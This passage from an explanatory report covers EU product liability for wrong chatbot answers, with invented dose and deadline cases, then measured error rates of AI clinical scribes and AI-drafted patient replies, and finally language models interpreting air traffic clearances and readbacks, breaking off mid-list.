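Under Article 9, claimants who have presented enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, such as the record of a chatbot conversation. The defendant may even have to compile existing material into new documents. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and they can protect trade secrets. The law firm Freshfields notes that most continental European countries have no sophisticated disclosure procedures,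 so it is unclear how their courts will strike this balance.

Article 10 lets a court presume a defect or a causal link from other facts. The table lists the presumptions, with an example of each for a health assistant that stated a wrong dose.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | The developer withholds the record of the conversation |
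| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | The app lacks a safeguard that the law requires |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect | The app gives ten times the right dose in reply to a simple question |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | The user has the symptoms of an overdose |
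| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | No expert can trace why the system produced the number |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, but the last one could still change how courts handle claims about language models. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of the complexity that can make proof excessively difficult, and claimants don't have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes their task harder. They only need to show that the defect or the causal link is likely, whereas national law often requires a high degree of probability. Bertuzzi reported in *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* (2024) that Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor who co-wrote the European Law Institute's paper, described this presumption as a "loose cannon", since judges in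 different countries could use it in ways that are difficult to foresee.

### A tenfold dose

Two invented cases show where the directive helps and where it doesn't. In the first, Anna has lost the leaflet for her tablets, which gives the dose as 5 milligrams a day. She asks a health assistant app for the dose, and its answer is 50 milligrams. She takes that amount, spends a week in hospital and loses €1,500 in wages.

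Her lawyer must first show that the app is a product, because the directive does not cover services as such. The European Law Institute proposes to ask who is using the software, and compares a person driving their own car with a passenger in a taxi. Its four suggested criteria are who chose the software, who decides when it runs, who enters the prompts, and who checks the output. Anna does all four, so the app is a product. If her doctor had asked a similar system and passed on the dose, the doctor would have been the user and provided a service. Anna could still sue the developer under the directive, but a claim against the doctor would depend on national law.

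Her injury is a kind of damage the directive covers, and so are the lost wages, because they result from the injury. Compensation for pain depends on national law.

Anna could rely on the presumption about obvious malfunctions to establish the defect. The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. The European Law Institute observes that this presumption requires some idea of what the product should never do. A dosage meets that requirement well, because the leaflet states the right number and the developer could hardly call 50 an intended answer. Her case would be harder if the app had recommended a dose at the upper end of what doctors prescribe.

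A notice that AI can make mistakes would protect this developer less than it protected OpenAI in Georgia. Under Recital 31, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and Article 15 prevents a company from limiting its liability to the injured person by contract. The notice could still matter, because a court considers how a product is presented when it decides what safety people can expect, and the court can reduce the compensation if Anna was at fault herself, for instance by ignoring a leaflet in front of her.

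The developer might also point out that Anna chose to swallow the tablets. According to the European Law Institute, the directive leaves cases where software only prompts a person to make a harmful decision to national law, which varies between countries. Anna's position is fairly strong because an app that answers questions about doses invites people to follow the answers.

In most countries, a manufacturer also has a defence if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the particular developer knew. Researchers have documented false output from language models for years, so a developer could not plausibly claim that the general problem was undiscoverable. It might instead argue that nobody could have discovered this exact failure before Anna typed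 her question. Whether the defence succeeds may depend on how narrowly a court defines the defect, which the directive does not specify.

### A missed deadline

Ben has lost his job and wants to sue his former employer for €20,000. The law gives him 30 days to file, but a legal assistant app tells him he has 60. He files on day 45, and the court rejects the claim as too late.

Ben's app is also a product, and its error is just as clear as the one in Anna's, but he has suffered no injury and no damage to his property or data. His loss is a pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss that does not follow from any such harm, and Recital 24 excludes it. The European Law Institute gives the similar example of someone who loses money through flawed investment software. Anna can therefore recover her €1,500, but Ben probably cannot recover his €20,000.

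Article 6 covers the destruction of "any property", so his lawyer could argue that a legal claim is an asset and that the app destroyed it. That argument is unlikely to succeed given the recital, and it fits badly with the definition of a defect, which concerns safety rather than usefulness. The European Law Institute explains that if a product counted as defective just for doing its job badly, manufacturers would become liable for all sorts of financial losses. Moffatt's claim over Air Canada's refund policy would have faced the same problem.

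Ben can still sue for breach of contract or negligence, since the directive leaves those claims to national law. A negligence claim might have been easier under the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 alongside its draft of the product liability rules. It would have given claimants access to evidence and presumptions about fault and causation. Wagner saw no urgent case for it, partly because it would not have created new grounds for suing, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Ben must therefore prove carelessness with whatever evidence his country's procedure lets him obtain, while Article 10 reduces that difficulty for Anna.

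### Whether wrong text is a product or mere information

Anna could also lose because of another sentence in Recital 13: "Information is not, however, to be considered a product". The recital adds that product liability should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. If a chatbot's answer is only information, the developer is not strictly liable for it, however dangerous it is.

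The exclusion recalls an Austrian case about horseradish. In December 2016 a regional edition of the *Kronen-Zeitung* printed a column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader kept the horseradish on her ankle for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction. She sued the publisher for €4,400, according to Courthouse News. Two Austrian courts dismissed her claim, and the country's Supreme Court asked the EU's highest court whether the newspaper was a defective product.

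The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) that wrong advice printed in a newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. The judges treated the advice as a service and the newspaper as its medium. Only a product's own characteristics can make it defective, and the advice was not one of them because it concerned neither the newspaper's presentation nor its use. The reader could still sue on other grounds, such as fault.

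The horseradish case closely resembles Anna's. One wrong word made a safe instruction harmful, and the reader was hurt because she followed it, though the error was a factor of 60 rather than Anna's 10. Wagner thinks such cases should stay outside the directive even when the medium is digital. His examples are an e-book that repeats the horseradish advice and a smartphone app that gives wrong advice about edible mushrooms. This reading is consistent, because the same sentence would have the same legal effect in print and on a screen. Including AI systems in the directive would still serve a purpose, because software that steers a car can injure people without giving anyone advice. Wagner admits, however, that the recital is unclear. It also excludes "mere source code", although all software runs on source code.

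The European Law Institute distinguishes between text that a system displays and text that it generates. It illustrates this with three versions of the horseradish case, set on a social media platform. In the first, a user mistypes eight minutes as eight hours and the platform's AI system shows the post unchanged. The institute treats the post as information, like the text of a newspaper. In the second, the AI system writes the recipe itself from several sources and gets the time wrong. The platform is then liable as the manufacturer of a defective product, because the system's functioning caused the injury. In the third, the AI system doesn't write anything, but an error in its training makes it show only the post with the wrong time and hide many correct ones. The institute also considers this a fault in the software.

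This distinction addresses the reasoning in *Krone* better than Wagner's reading does. The error in the horseradish advice had nothing to do with the newspaper's paper, ink or printing, and the same press could have printed the correct treatment time. A chatbot's wrong answer, however, results from a fault in the software's operation. The Munich court reasoned similarly when it held that Google's reworded summaries were Google's own statements. Wagner's mushroom example may not conflict with the institute's view, because he does not specify whether the app displays a written guide or identifies the mushroom itself.

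Bertuzzi gives another reason *Krone* might not apply when a model is part of a larger product. The directive treats some digital services as components, such as the traffic data in a navigation system, which is plainly information. A language model that supplies dosages to a medicine dispenser might count as a component in the same way.

Under the institute's test, Anna's claim would depend on how the app got its number. If it copied "50" exactly from a web page with a misprint, the developer could argue that it only displayed information. If the page gave 5 and the app changed it to 50, the error lies in the software. The outcome would therefore depend on the record of what the system retrieved, which only the developer has. For that reason, the disclosure duty in Article 9 may matter more to Anna than any of the presumptions.

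The institute describes its view as tentative, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question. The Court ruled on the horseradish column in June 2021, four and a half years after the column appeared in December 2016. At the same pace, it would rule in mid-2031 on a chatbot answer given in January 2027.

### How far the national laws have got

EU directives generally take effect through national laws, which the 27 member states had to pass by December 9, 2026. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reported on August 17 that Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had passed theirs. Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden had published bills. In June, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) had listed 13 countries without meaningful public progress, including France, Spain and Belgium. Lithuania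 and Cyprus were also on that list but had made progress by August. In a country that misses the deadline, someone like Anna would have to rely mainly on the older national law.

The directive forbids countries to make their rules stricter or looser except where it allows a choice, but their draft laws already differ. Sweden and Finland left the word "excessive" out of the last presumption in the table, so a claimant there might need to show only that proof is difficult. Finland's draft also omits the defence for undiscoverable defects, as the directive permits. Anna would have a better chance in Finland than in Germany, whose bill keeps both the word and the defence.

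### The postponed duties in the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI systems, affects product liability claims because a product that breaches mandatory safety rules can be presumed defective. The Act's strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk and include managing risks, controlling data quality and keeping logs. Under Recital 46 of the product liability directive, a product that lacks legally required logging can be presumed defective. A claimant who proved that breach would not have to prove what was wrong with the model.

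For now, claimants can't use the high-risk duties this way. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Until then, someone injured by a health assistant would have to cite a different mandatory rule, such as one on medical devices, if the app falls under it.

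Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, such as giving information to companies that build on their models. Bertuzzi suggests that a developer that failed to disclose a relevant limitation might face a presumption of defect as well. He expects defects to be much easier to prove for a finished application than for the model inside it, because the rules for high-risk applications are more demanding.

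### Insurance and who finally pays

Liability without fault rests partly on an argument about insurance. In 1944 the California judge Roger Traynor reasoned that an injury can be a heavy burden for one consumer, while the manufacturer can insure against it and spread the cost through the price of its goods. Wagner traces the 1985 directive to this argument. The argument works for AI only if insurers will cover wrong output at a price that developers and deployers can afford.

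*The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a June 2026 commentary by the law firm Jones Day, reports that insurers already take the new rules into account when they set premiums, and that they are tightening policy conditions and demanding more of manufacturers that want cover. The commentary names no insurer and gives no figures, so the size of these changes is unclear. It also reports that Sweden and Germany want to keep the defence for undiscoverable defects, partly so that insurance prices remain predictable.

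Insurance matters most to small companies that put their name on someone else's model. If the model is defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either company, and the one that pays can normally try to recover the money from the other. The directive lets small software suppliers have their customers waive this right by contract, and Bertuzzi expects that large AI companies might ask for the same concession in their licences. A small clinic that had agreed to this, and whose insurance excluded AI errors, would have to pay for the model's mistake itself. If the clinic went bankrupt before paying, the injured person could still sue the model's developer, but would have to show that the model was a defective component, not just that the clinic's app gave a wrong answer.

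## Clinical notes and patient messages drafted by AI

AI systems do put wrong doses into draft clinical notes, although Anna's tenfold dose was an invented example. Many doctors now use an AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record. Others use AI to draft replies to patients' written questions. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists who have never met the patient may act on a dose, symptom or allergy recorded in a note. The main safeguard is the doctor, who is supposed to read and correct each draft before signing or sending it.

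### From the consultation to the record

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she has no chest pain, takes 50 milligrams of a blood pressure drug each day and is allergic to penicillin. Speech recognition software transcribes the recorded conversation, and a language model condenses the transcript into a note. The doctor corrects and signs the note, which then goes into the patient's record. This process can change or omit any of the three facts.

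The speech recognition software might mishear "fifty" as "fifteen". Some of its mistakes are easy to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a cardiology clinic where the software turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care", and the heart drug nebivolol into "patient reports no fun". Mistakes about who is speaking are less obvious. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a 2026 review, explains that they can turn a clinician's question into something the patient reported. If the doctor asks about chest pain and the software attributes the words to the patient, the note may record a symptom she denied.

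Speech recognition can also add words that nobody said. In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings used to study the language disorder aphasia. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1 percent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. Of those inventions, 38 percent were harmful, for example because they described violence or implied a false authority. Long pauses made inventions more likely, and such pauses also occur in consultations, for instance while a doctor listens to a patient's chest. Whisper invents text far more often when a recording contains no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which the large-v3 version produced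 text for 40.3 percent of such recordings.

When a patient speaks through an interpreter, an AI scribe may also record the interpreter's mistakes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports a simulation with 20 interpreter errors, in which one scribe repeated 11 in the note and another repeated 12. Ten of the 20 errors were in interpreting what patients said. The first scribe repeated eight of these, and the second repeated all ten.

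A correct transcript does not guarantee a correct note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three commercial scribes and found errors in doses, denied symptoms and allergies:

- A doctor told a patient to take up to two 500-milligram paracetamol tablets four times a day. The note gave "500mg up to four times daily", which is half the dose.
- A patient reported inflamed knees, and the examination found swelling and redness. The note recorded that the patient denied both.
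- A doctor asked about allergies and the patient answered. The note recorded a prescription but nothing about allergies.

The scribes invented allergies too. A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to the allergy question, and the note listed an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Two of the three products also recorded physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone. In one consultation, the doctor said that an examination was impossible, but the note described the patient's rash as an examination finding. A scribe with a camera, tested in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, still recorded a patient's prawn allergy as "nil known" and a drug strength of 145 milligrams as 160.

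An error that the doctor misses can spread after they sign the note, because hospitals also use AI to summarise patients' records. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) describes an experiment that added synthetic AI notes to hospital records from before language models. Some notes mentioned possible diagnoses that the evidence did not support. Other language models repeated these diagnoses in their summaries, and standard quality scores did not detect them. A doctor who later sees the same diagnosis in both the note and the summary might take the summary as confirmation of the note.

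### How often the drafts are wrong

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) counted invented and omitted content separately in AI-drafted clinical notes. They ran 18 experiments, each on 25 consultations. Most experiments tried a different way of getting GPT-4 to write the notes from transcripts. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

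Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47 percent) contained something the transcript did not support. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712 (3.45 percent) contained relevant information that the notes left out. These percentages have different denominators, so averages per note are easier to compare. On average, a note contained 0.4 unsupported sentences and left out relevant information from 3.8 transcript sentences.

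The doctors called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Of the hallucinations, 44 percent were major, compared with 17 percent of the omissions. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. This holds when comparing one hallucination with one omission, but omissions were so much more common that there were 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations. Fifty-six of the hallucinations were negations, which reversed a clinical fact.

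Better instructions reduced errors considerably. One revised version told the model to always state whether the patient had drug allergies, keep quantities and include important denials. Major omissions fell from 24 to 10 across the 25 notes, and major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1. Another version produced no major omissions and two major hallucinations. However, the researchers improved and compared the instructions using the same consultations, so the results might be worse on new ones. The researchers all worked for Tortus, a company whose product writes such notes. The study used GPT-4, which is now long out of date.

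In July and August 2024, 31 physicians in a pilot at University of California, Davis clinics used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report the physicians' evaluations of 356 of the drafts. The physicians found omissions in 18 percent and hallucinations in 11.5 percent. In 9.3 percent, they found something said during the visit that did not belong in the note or that the scribe attributed to the wrong person. Some drafts had more than one of these problems, and 68 percent had no problems.

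In 5.3 percent of the drafts, the physicians found an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day would get about one such draft a day. The physicians judged notes from their own visits, usually a few hours later and without checking them against a transcript, so the figures include only errors they noticed.

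Fox and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing every note with a transcript. They put 142 consultations through the three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and obtained 565 notes. A language model flagged 5,898 possible errors in the notes as important. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. After this check, 618 errors remained, and 31.3 percent of the notes contained at least one. The share falls to 24.8 percent without invented names, sexes and dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might have got right.

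Two clinicians checked samples of the surviving errors and upheld 20 of 21 in one sample and 12 of 12 in the other. They also checked 13 errors that the models had rejected and judged all of them genuine. This suggests that the models' standard was stricter than a doctor's. Fox and colleagues then rechecked the possible errors in 115 of the notes under different standards.

| Reviewer | Instruction | Notes with at least one error |
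|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Reject an alleged error if there is any defensible reason to | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | The same | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle disagreements | The same | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected | 96.5% |

The notes were the same, so the whole difference between 27.8 and 96.5 percent comes from how they were reviewed. An error rate in a scribe vendor's brochure therefore means little unless the vendor explains what its reviewers counted. Different standards may also explain much of the disagreement about how common omissions are. Omissions made up 54 to 86 percent of all errors in three earlier audits, but 23 percent in the audit by Fox and colleagues. The share of notes with an omission is more consistent, at 15.4 percent in the Fox audit and 18 percent at Davis.

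### Why omissions are harder to notice

A doctor may notice an invented allergy when reading the note, but can catch a missing one only by remembering what the patient said or by already having a list of what the note should contain. An expert quoted in The Hospitalist points out that the rest of the note still reads coherently. Some information never reaches the AI scribe, such as an examination finding that the doctor notices but does not say aloud, and a transcript would not reveal that gap either.

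Language models also have difficulty detecting omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, made pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, and asked language models to score both against the transcript. They measured how well the scores separated the flawed note from the correct one, with 0.5 meaning guesswork. Eight versions of the checker scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was a missing fact. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among several answers did not make the checkers useful for detecting omissions.

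What helped was to replace the question "is anything missing?" with a list. The model first wrote down every fact the transcript established, then looked for each one in the note. The most sensitive version flagged 36.9 percent of the notes with an omission and 6.2 percent of the complete ones. Suppose 154 of 1,000 notes have an omission, the rate in the scribe audit. At these rates the checker would flag

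154 × 0.369 ≈ 57 notes with an omission, and 846 × 0.062 ≈ 52 complete notes.

About half of the checker's warnings would be correct, but it would miss 97 notes with omissions. Results in a clinic could differ, because Fox and colleagues had to recalibrate the checker when they moved from their test set to the commercial scribes' notes.

Neither of their methods worked when the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. About a third of the facts in their correct notes appeared more than once. If a penicillin allergy appears in the account of an old illness but not in the allergy list, a checker may count it as recorded, even though a pharmacist who reads only the list will not see it.

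### Whether doctors catch the errors

Biro and colleagues published the most direct test of human review in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports the results. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients and could edit each one before sending it. Four drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

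Each of the four errors was missed by at least 65 percent of the physicians, so on average they caught no more than 1.4. Only one physician corrected all four. Afterwards, 90 percent said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75 percent believed the drafts were safe to use.

Fox and colleagues report that physicians in this test caught omissions about as often as factual errors. The same may not be true for clinical notes. Someone reviewing a reply can reread the patient's message, which is usually short, but a doctor reviewing a note has to remember a whole conversation, perhaps after seeing several other patients.

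The test was small, and the physicians had no history with the patients and no real patient at risk, so they might be more careful in their own clinics. On the other hand, four of the 18 drafts (22 percent) were bad, about four times the share of drafts with a serious error at Davis. Biro and colleagues suggest that physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. If so, a more accurate system could make each remaining error harder to catch.

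The amount of editing physicians do is a poor measure of whether they catch errors, though hospitals often track it because software can count it automatically. For each faulty message in the simulation, 35 to 45 percent of the physicians sent the draft unchanged. Since at least 65 percent missed each error, at least 20 percent must have edited the message and left the error in. At Davis, physicians left 14.9 percent of 960 notes unedited, but those notes may have been correct, since about two thirds of the evaluated drafts had no problem.

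*From authoring to editing*, a later article on training doctors to use scribes, points out that studies of scribes in use have measured time and workload but not whether clinicians catch errors. The simulation allows only a rough estimate for notes. If physicians missed 65 percent of the serious errors found at Davis, about 34 of every 1,000 signed notes would contain one (1,000 × 0.053 × 0.65).

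A hospital could make the review more specific by having the doctor confirm the allergies, each dose and each denied symptom on screen. The doctor would then check a short list instead of searching the draft for any mistake, the same change that helped the automated checkers. This would still depend on the doctor reading the list rather than clicking through it.

### Errors without AI, and the time saved

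Doctors also make mistakes in notes they write themselves. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. In their own comparison, clinicians' notes contained slightly more unsupported statements than GPT-4's but fewer omissions. Fox and colleagues had language models compare 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with their transcripts. Every note contained at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note. The reviewers did not apply the strict standard of the scribe audit, so these figures do not show that clinicians are worse than scribes.

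In the largest direct comparison, notes written by people were rated higher than notes written by AI scribes. In the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former members of the US armed forces, 11 AI scribes and 18 people wrote notes from recordings of five staged consultations. The Hospitalist reports that two recordings included non-English accents, one had background noise and in one someone spoke through a medical mask. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher in all five cases, and the widest gap was 43.8 against 20.3 out of 50, for a patient with back pain, according to HealthDay's *Lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes*. The rating scale is not very dependable, though, since two ratings of the same note hardly agreed in an older study of emergency department notes.

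The human note-takers in that comparison had no patients waiting, and saving time is the main reason to use a scribe. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* reports a randomised trial of two products from November 2024 to January 2025. Doctors using Nabla spent 9.5 percent less time writing notes than doctors without a scribe, but those using Microsoft's DAX Copilot saw no significant change. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a review of 14 studies that found a moderate reduction in documentation work, but the results varied widely and most of the studies were weak. Doctors may value a scribe for other reasons. In the clinic where the software produced "plant care", they could look at the patient instead of the keyboard.

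The case for drafted messages is weaker. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted messages. Raters often judged the drafts at least as clear as doctors' own replies, and sometimes more empathetic. In clinics, however, doctors seldom used the drafts, almost always had to edit them, and did not consistently save time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which covers an analysis of 146,000 patient-doctor conversations, warns that errors in drafts can add to doctors' work.

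Careful checking also uses up some of the time saved. For a doctor who spends two hours a day on notes, a saving of 9.5 percent is about 11 minutes, or 34 seconds per note with 20 patients. If extra checks took longer than that, the doctor would finish later than without the scribe.

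## Language models interpreting air traffic control instructions

When an air traffic controller gives an instruction by radio, the pilot repeats its key parts and the controller listens for mistakes. Researchers are testing whether language models can help catch these mistakes. To do this, a model must identify exactly what the controller authorised.

### Clearances and readbacks

A clearance is a controller's permission for an aircraft to do something, often under stated conditions. In "Speedbird 129, climb to FL350 after RIVER", the callsign "Speedbird 129" identifies the aircraft, FL350 is a flight level of about 35,000 feet, and RIVER is a waypoint, a named point on the route. The pilot then repeats the clearance, which is called the readback.

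Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, point out that "climb to FL350" and "climb to FL350 after RIVER" share most of their words but authorise different actions at different times. The first lets the pilot climb at once, while the second keeps the aircraft at its current level until it has passed RIVER, perhaps because another aircraft will cross above it before then.

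*Lessons Learned from the Speech Recognition and Understanding project HAAWAII* (Jameel and Helmke, 2023) reports that 1 to 4 percent of readbacks contain an error and that controllers miss 40 to 60 percent of those errors. At those rates, controllers would miss between 4 and 24 errors in every 1,000 readbacks.

Companies already sell software to catch readback errors. Rohde & Schwarz's *CERTIUM AI* transcribes radio calls, extracts callsigns and clearances, and can pass them to radar displays or check for readback errors. *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (2026) describes a research system that checks for these errors using a language model trained on speech. It extracts the callsign, command and value from both the controller's instruction and the pilot's reply, then compares them. In one example, the pilot left the airline prefix "csa" out of the callsign but repeated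 the new radio frequency correctly, and the system rightly found no readback error.

Software that compares a controller's instruction with the pilot's readback can miss an error if the language model extracts either message incorrectly. Suppose the controller says "climb to FL350 after RIVER" and the pilot reads back "climb to FL350". If the model drops the condition when it processes the controller's instruction, the two extracted instructions will match and the software will raise no alarm.

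### What the models had to recover

Chang and colleagues, most of them at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, tested how well eight language models could extract actions and their details from 500 transcribed utterances from American and European air traffic. Five controllers first labelled each action, such as a change of altitude or a turn, and its details, such as the callsign, altitude, runway or condition. More than a third of the utterances contained several actions. The models then received the text and a list of permitted labels, and had to label the same actions and details.

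The researchers surveyed 40 controllers (30 from China, five from Singapore and five from India) to find out which mistakes matter most. The controllers rated how serious it would be to miss or misinterpret each kind of item on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers then rounded the average ratings to a few weights.

| Item | Average severity | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 8.82 | 1.0 |
| Runway | 8.82 | 1.0 |
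| Callsign | 8.78 | 1.0 |
| Heading | 7.15 | 0.8 |
| Condition | 5.10 | 0.5 |
| Frequency | 3.90 | 0.4 |
| Speed | 2.55 | 0.4 |

The controllers disagreed most about the conditions in instructions, which is understandable because "after RIVER" may keep two aircraft apart, while "when ready" only gives the pilot some choice about when to act.

### A score that one missing item can sink

The standard measure in this kind of test is the F1 score, which here gives every labelled item equal weight. Chang and colleagues compare it with two scores that use the controllers' weights. For each item i that an action requires, let wᵢ be its weight, and let mᵢ be 1 if the model recovered the item exactly and 0 if it did not. The linear score is the recovered share of the total weight:

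linear score = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The geometric score averages logarithms instead:

geometric score = exp(Σ wᵢ ln(ε + mᵢ) / Σ wᵢ)

The constant ε is 0.00001 and avoids taking the logarithm of zero. If the model fails to identify the action at all, both scores are zero.

The clearance for Speedbird 129 has a callsign with weight 1, an altitude with weight 1 and a condition with weight 0.5, for a total of 2.5. If the model loses the condition, the linear score is 2/2.5, or 0.80. In the geometric score, the recovered items contribute almost nothing, because ln(1.00001) is nearly zero. The lost condition contributes 0.5 × ln(0.00001), or about −5.76. Dividing by 2.5 gives −2.30, so the geometric score is exp(−2.30), or about 0.10.

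| Item lost | Linear score | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Condition | 0.80 | about 0.10 |
| Altitude | 0.60 | about 0.01 |
| Callsign and altitude | 0.20 | about 0.0001 |

A climb instruction with no altitude gets 60 percent credit under the linear score but almost none under the geometric score, where a correct callsign and condition do not make up for the missing altitude.

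If u is the missing share of the weight, the linear score is 1 − u and the geometric score is approximately 10 to the power −5u. The two scores always rank answers for a single action in the same order, but their averages over many instructions can rank models differently. Suppose model A handles half of its clearances perfectly and loses the altitude in the other half, while model B loses the condition every time. Both average 0.80 on the linear score, but on the geometric score A averages about 0.5 and B only 0.10. The average geometric score depends mostly on how many answers are complete. A's higher score does not show that it is safer, since it loses the altitude in half of its clearances.

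The controllers' weights make little difference. When Chang and colleagues gave every item the same weight, the best model's geometric score moved from 0.541 to 0.530, and the ranking of all eight models stayed the same. They also report that changing ε across four orders of magnitude left the scores unchanged at the precision they used. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, since an ε of 0.001 would raise the score for a lost condition from 0.10 to 0.25. The ranking could well stay the same despite such a change.

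Controllers' judgments support the geometric score. Five controllers rated each of 200 model outputs on whether it preserved the instruction's operational meaning. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with the geometric score, 0.59 with the linear score and 0.44 with F1. In another test, controllers chose the safer of two outputs, and the geometric score matched their choice 76 percent of the time, against 41 percent for F1. F1 was bound to do badly on this second test because the researchers had built the pairs so that the output with the higher F1 score lost something critical.

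### What the models recovered

The table shows the results when the models received only the labels and their definitions, without worked examples.

| Model | F1 score | Geometric score | Utterances with every required item recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.737 | 0.541 | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.720 | 0.451 | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.667 | 0.487 | 41.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.647 | 0.338 | 25.8% |
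| qwen-plus | 0.644 | 0.343 | 27.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.634 | 0.431 | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.546 | 0.255 | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.308 | 0.109 | 8.0% |

Chang and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns a semantic-safety gap. The two scores have different scales, so the gap of 0.196 for GPT-5.4 is not a failure rate. The last column shows that GPT-5.4 recovered everything required in 221 of the 500 utterances.

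The scores also rank the models differently. GPT-4o-mini has a slightly higher F1 score than Claude Haiku 4.5, but it recovered every required item in only 25.8 percent of utterances, compared with 36.2 percent for Haiku. Someone choosing by F1 would therefore pick the model that more often missed at least one required item.

A high F1 score can also hide a serious error in a single instruction. One controller told "norshuttle four five zero two" to climb to flight level 340 and be level by the waypoint Kilnu. Haiku merged the airline's name with the waypoint, producing "kilnu norshuttle", and gave no callsign. Its F1 score for that utterance was 0.889, but its output no longer linked the climb instruction to any aircraft, and the geometric score was 0.01.

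### How much of the shortfall is loss of meaning

Some of these failures are disagreements about where a label should begin and end. The reference labels split "turn left heading two eight zero" into an action, "turn left", and a value, "heading two eight zero". Models often labelled the whole phrase as the action. The scoring counts this as a missing heading, even though a controller or another program could still read the number.

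GPT-5.4 kept the number somewhere in the relevant part of its answer for 86 of the 93 utterances with a numeric heading, and Qwen3-8B did so for 69. By the exact rule, the four models used in the prompting experiments averaged only 21 percent recall for headings. Most headings counted as missing therefore had the wrong boundaries, although GPT-5.4 left seven numbers out of the relevant part entirely and Qwen3-8B left out 24. The controllers also sometimes disagreed about boundaries, and the average F1 score between two controllers' independent labels was 0.84.

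Conditions raise a different difficulty because the label covers both "after passing Kolad" and "radar contact", which tells a pilot that the controller has identified the aircraft on radar. Leaving out "radar contact" therefore counts as a missing condition, just as leaving out the point where a turn should begin does. When Chang and colleagues made conditions optional, GPT-5.4's geometric score rose from 0.54 to 0.71, close to its F1 score. The size of the gap between the two scores thus depends heavily on how many of the missing conditions would have changed what the pilot did.

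### Judging whether a readback is safe

The second part of the test asked models to judge readbacks. The researchers constructed 1,000 of them from controllers' instructions, with 100 in each of ten categories. Three categories were correct, including readbacks with "uh" added or a number spoken in a different format. The other seven contained errors at three levels of severity:

- high, such as a wrong speed or frequency, or a missing condition;
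- critical, such as a wrong altitude or another aircraft's callsign;
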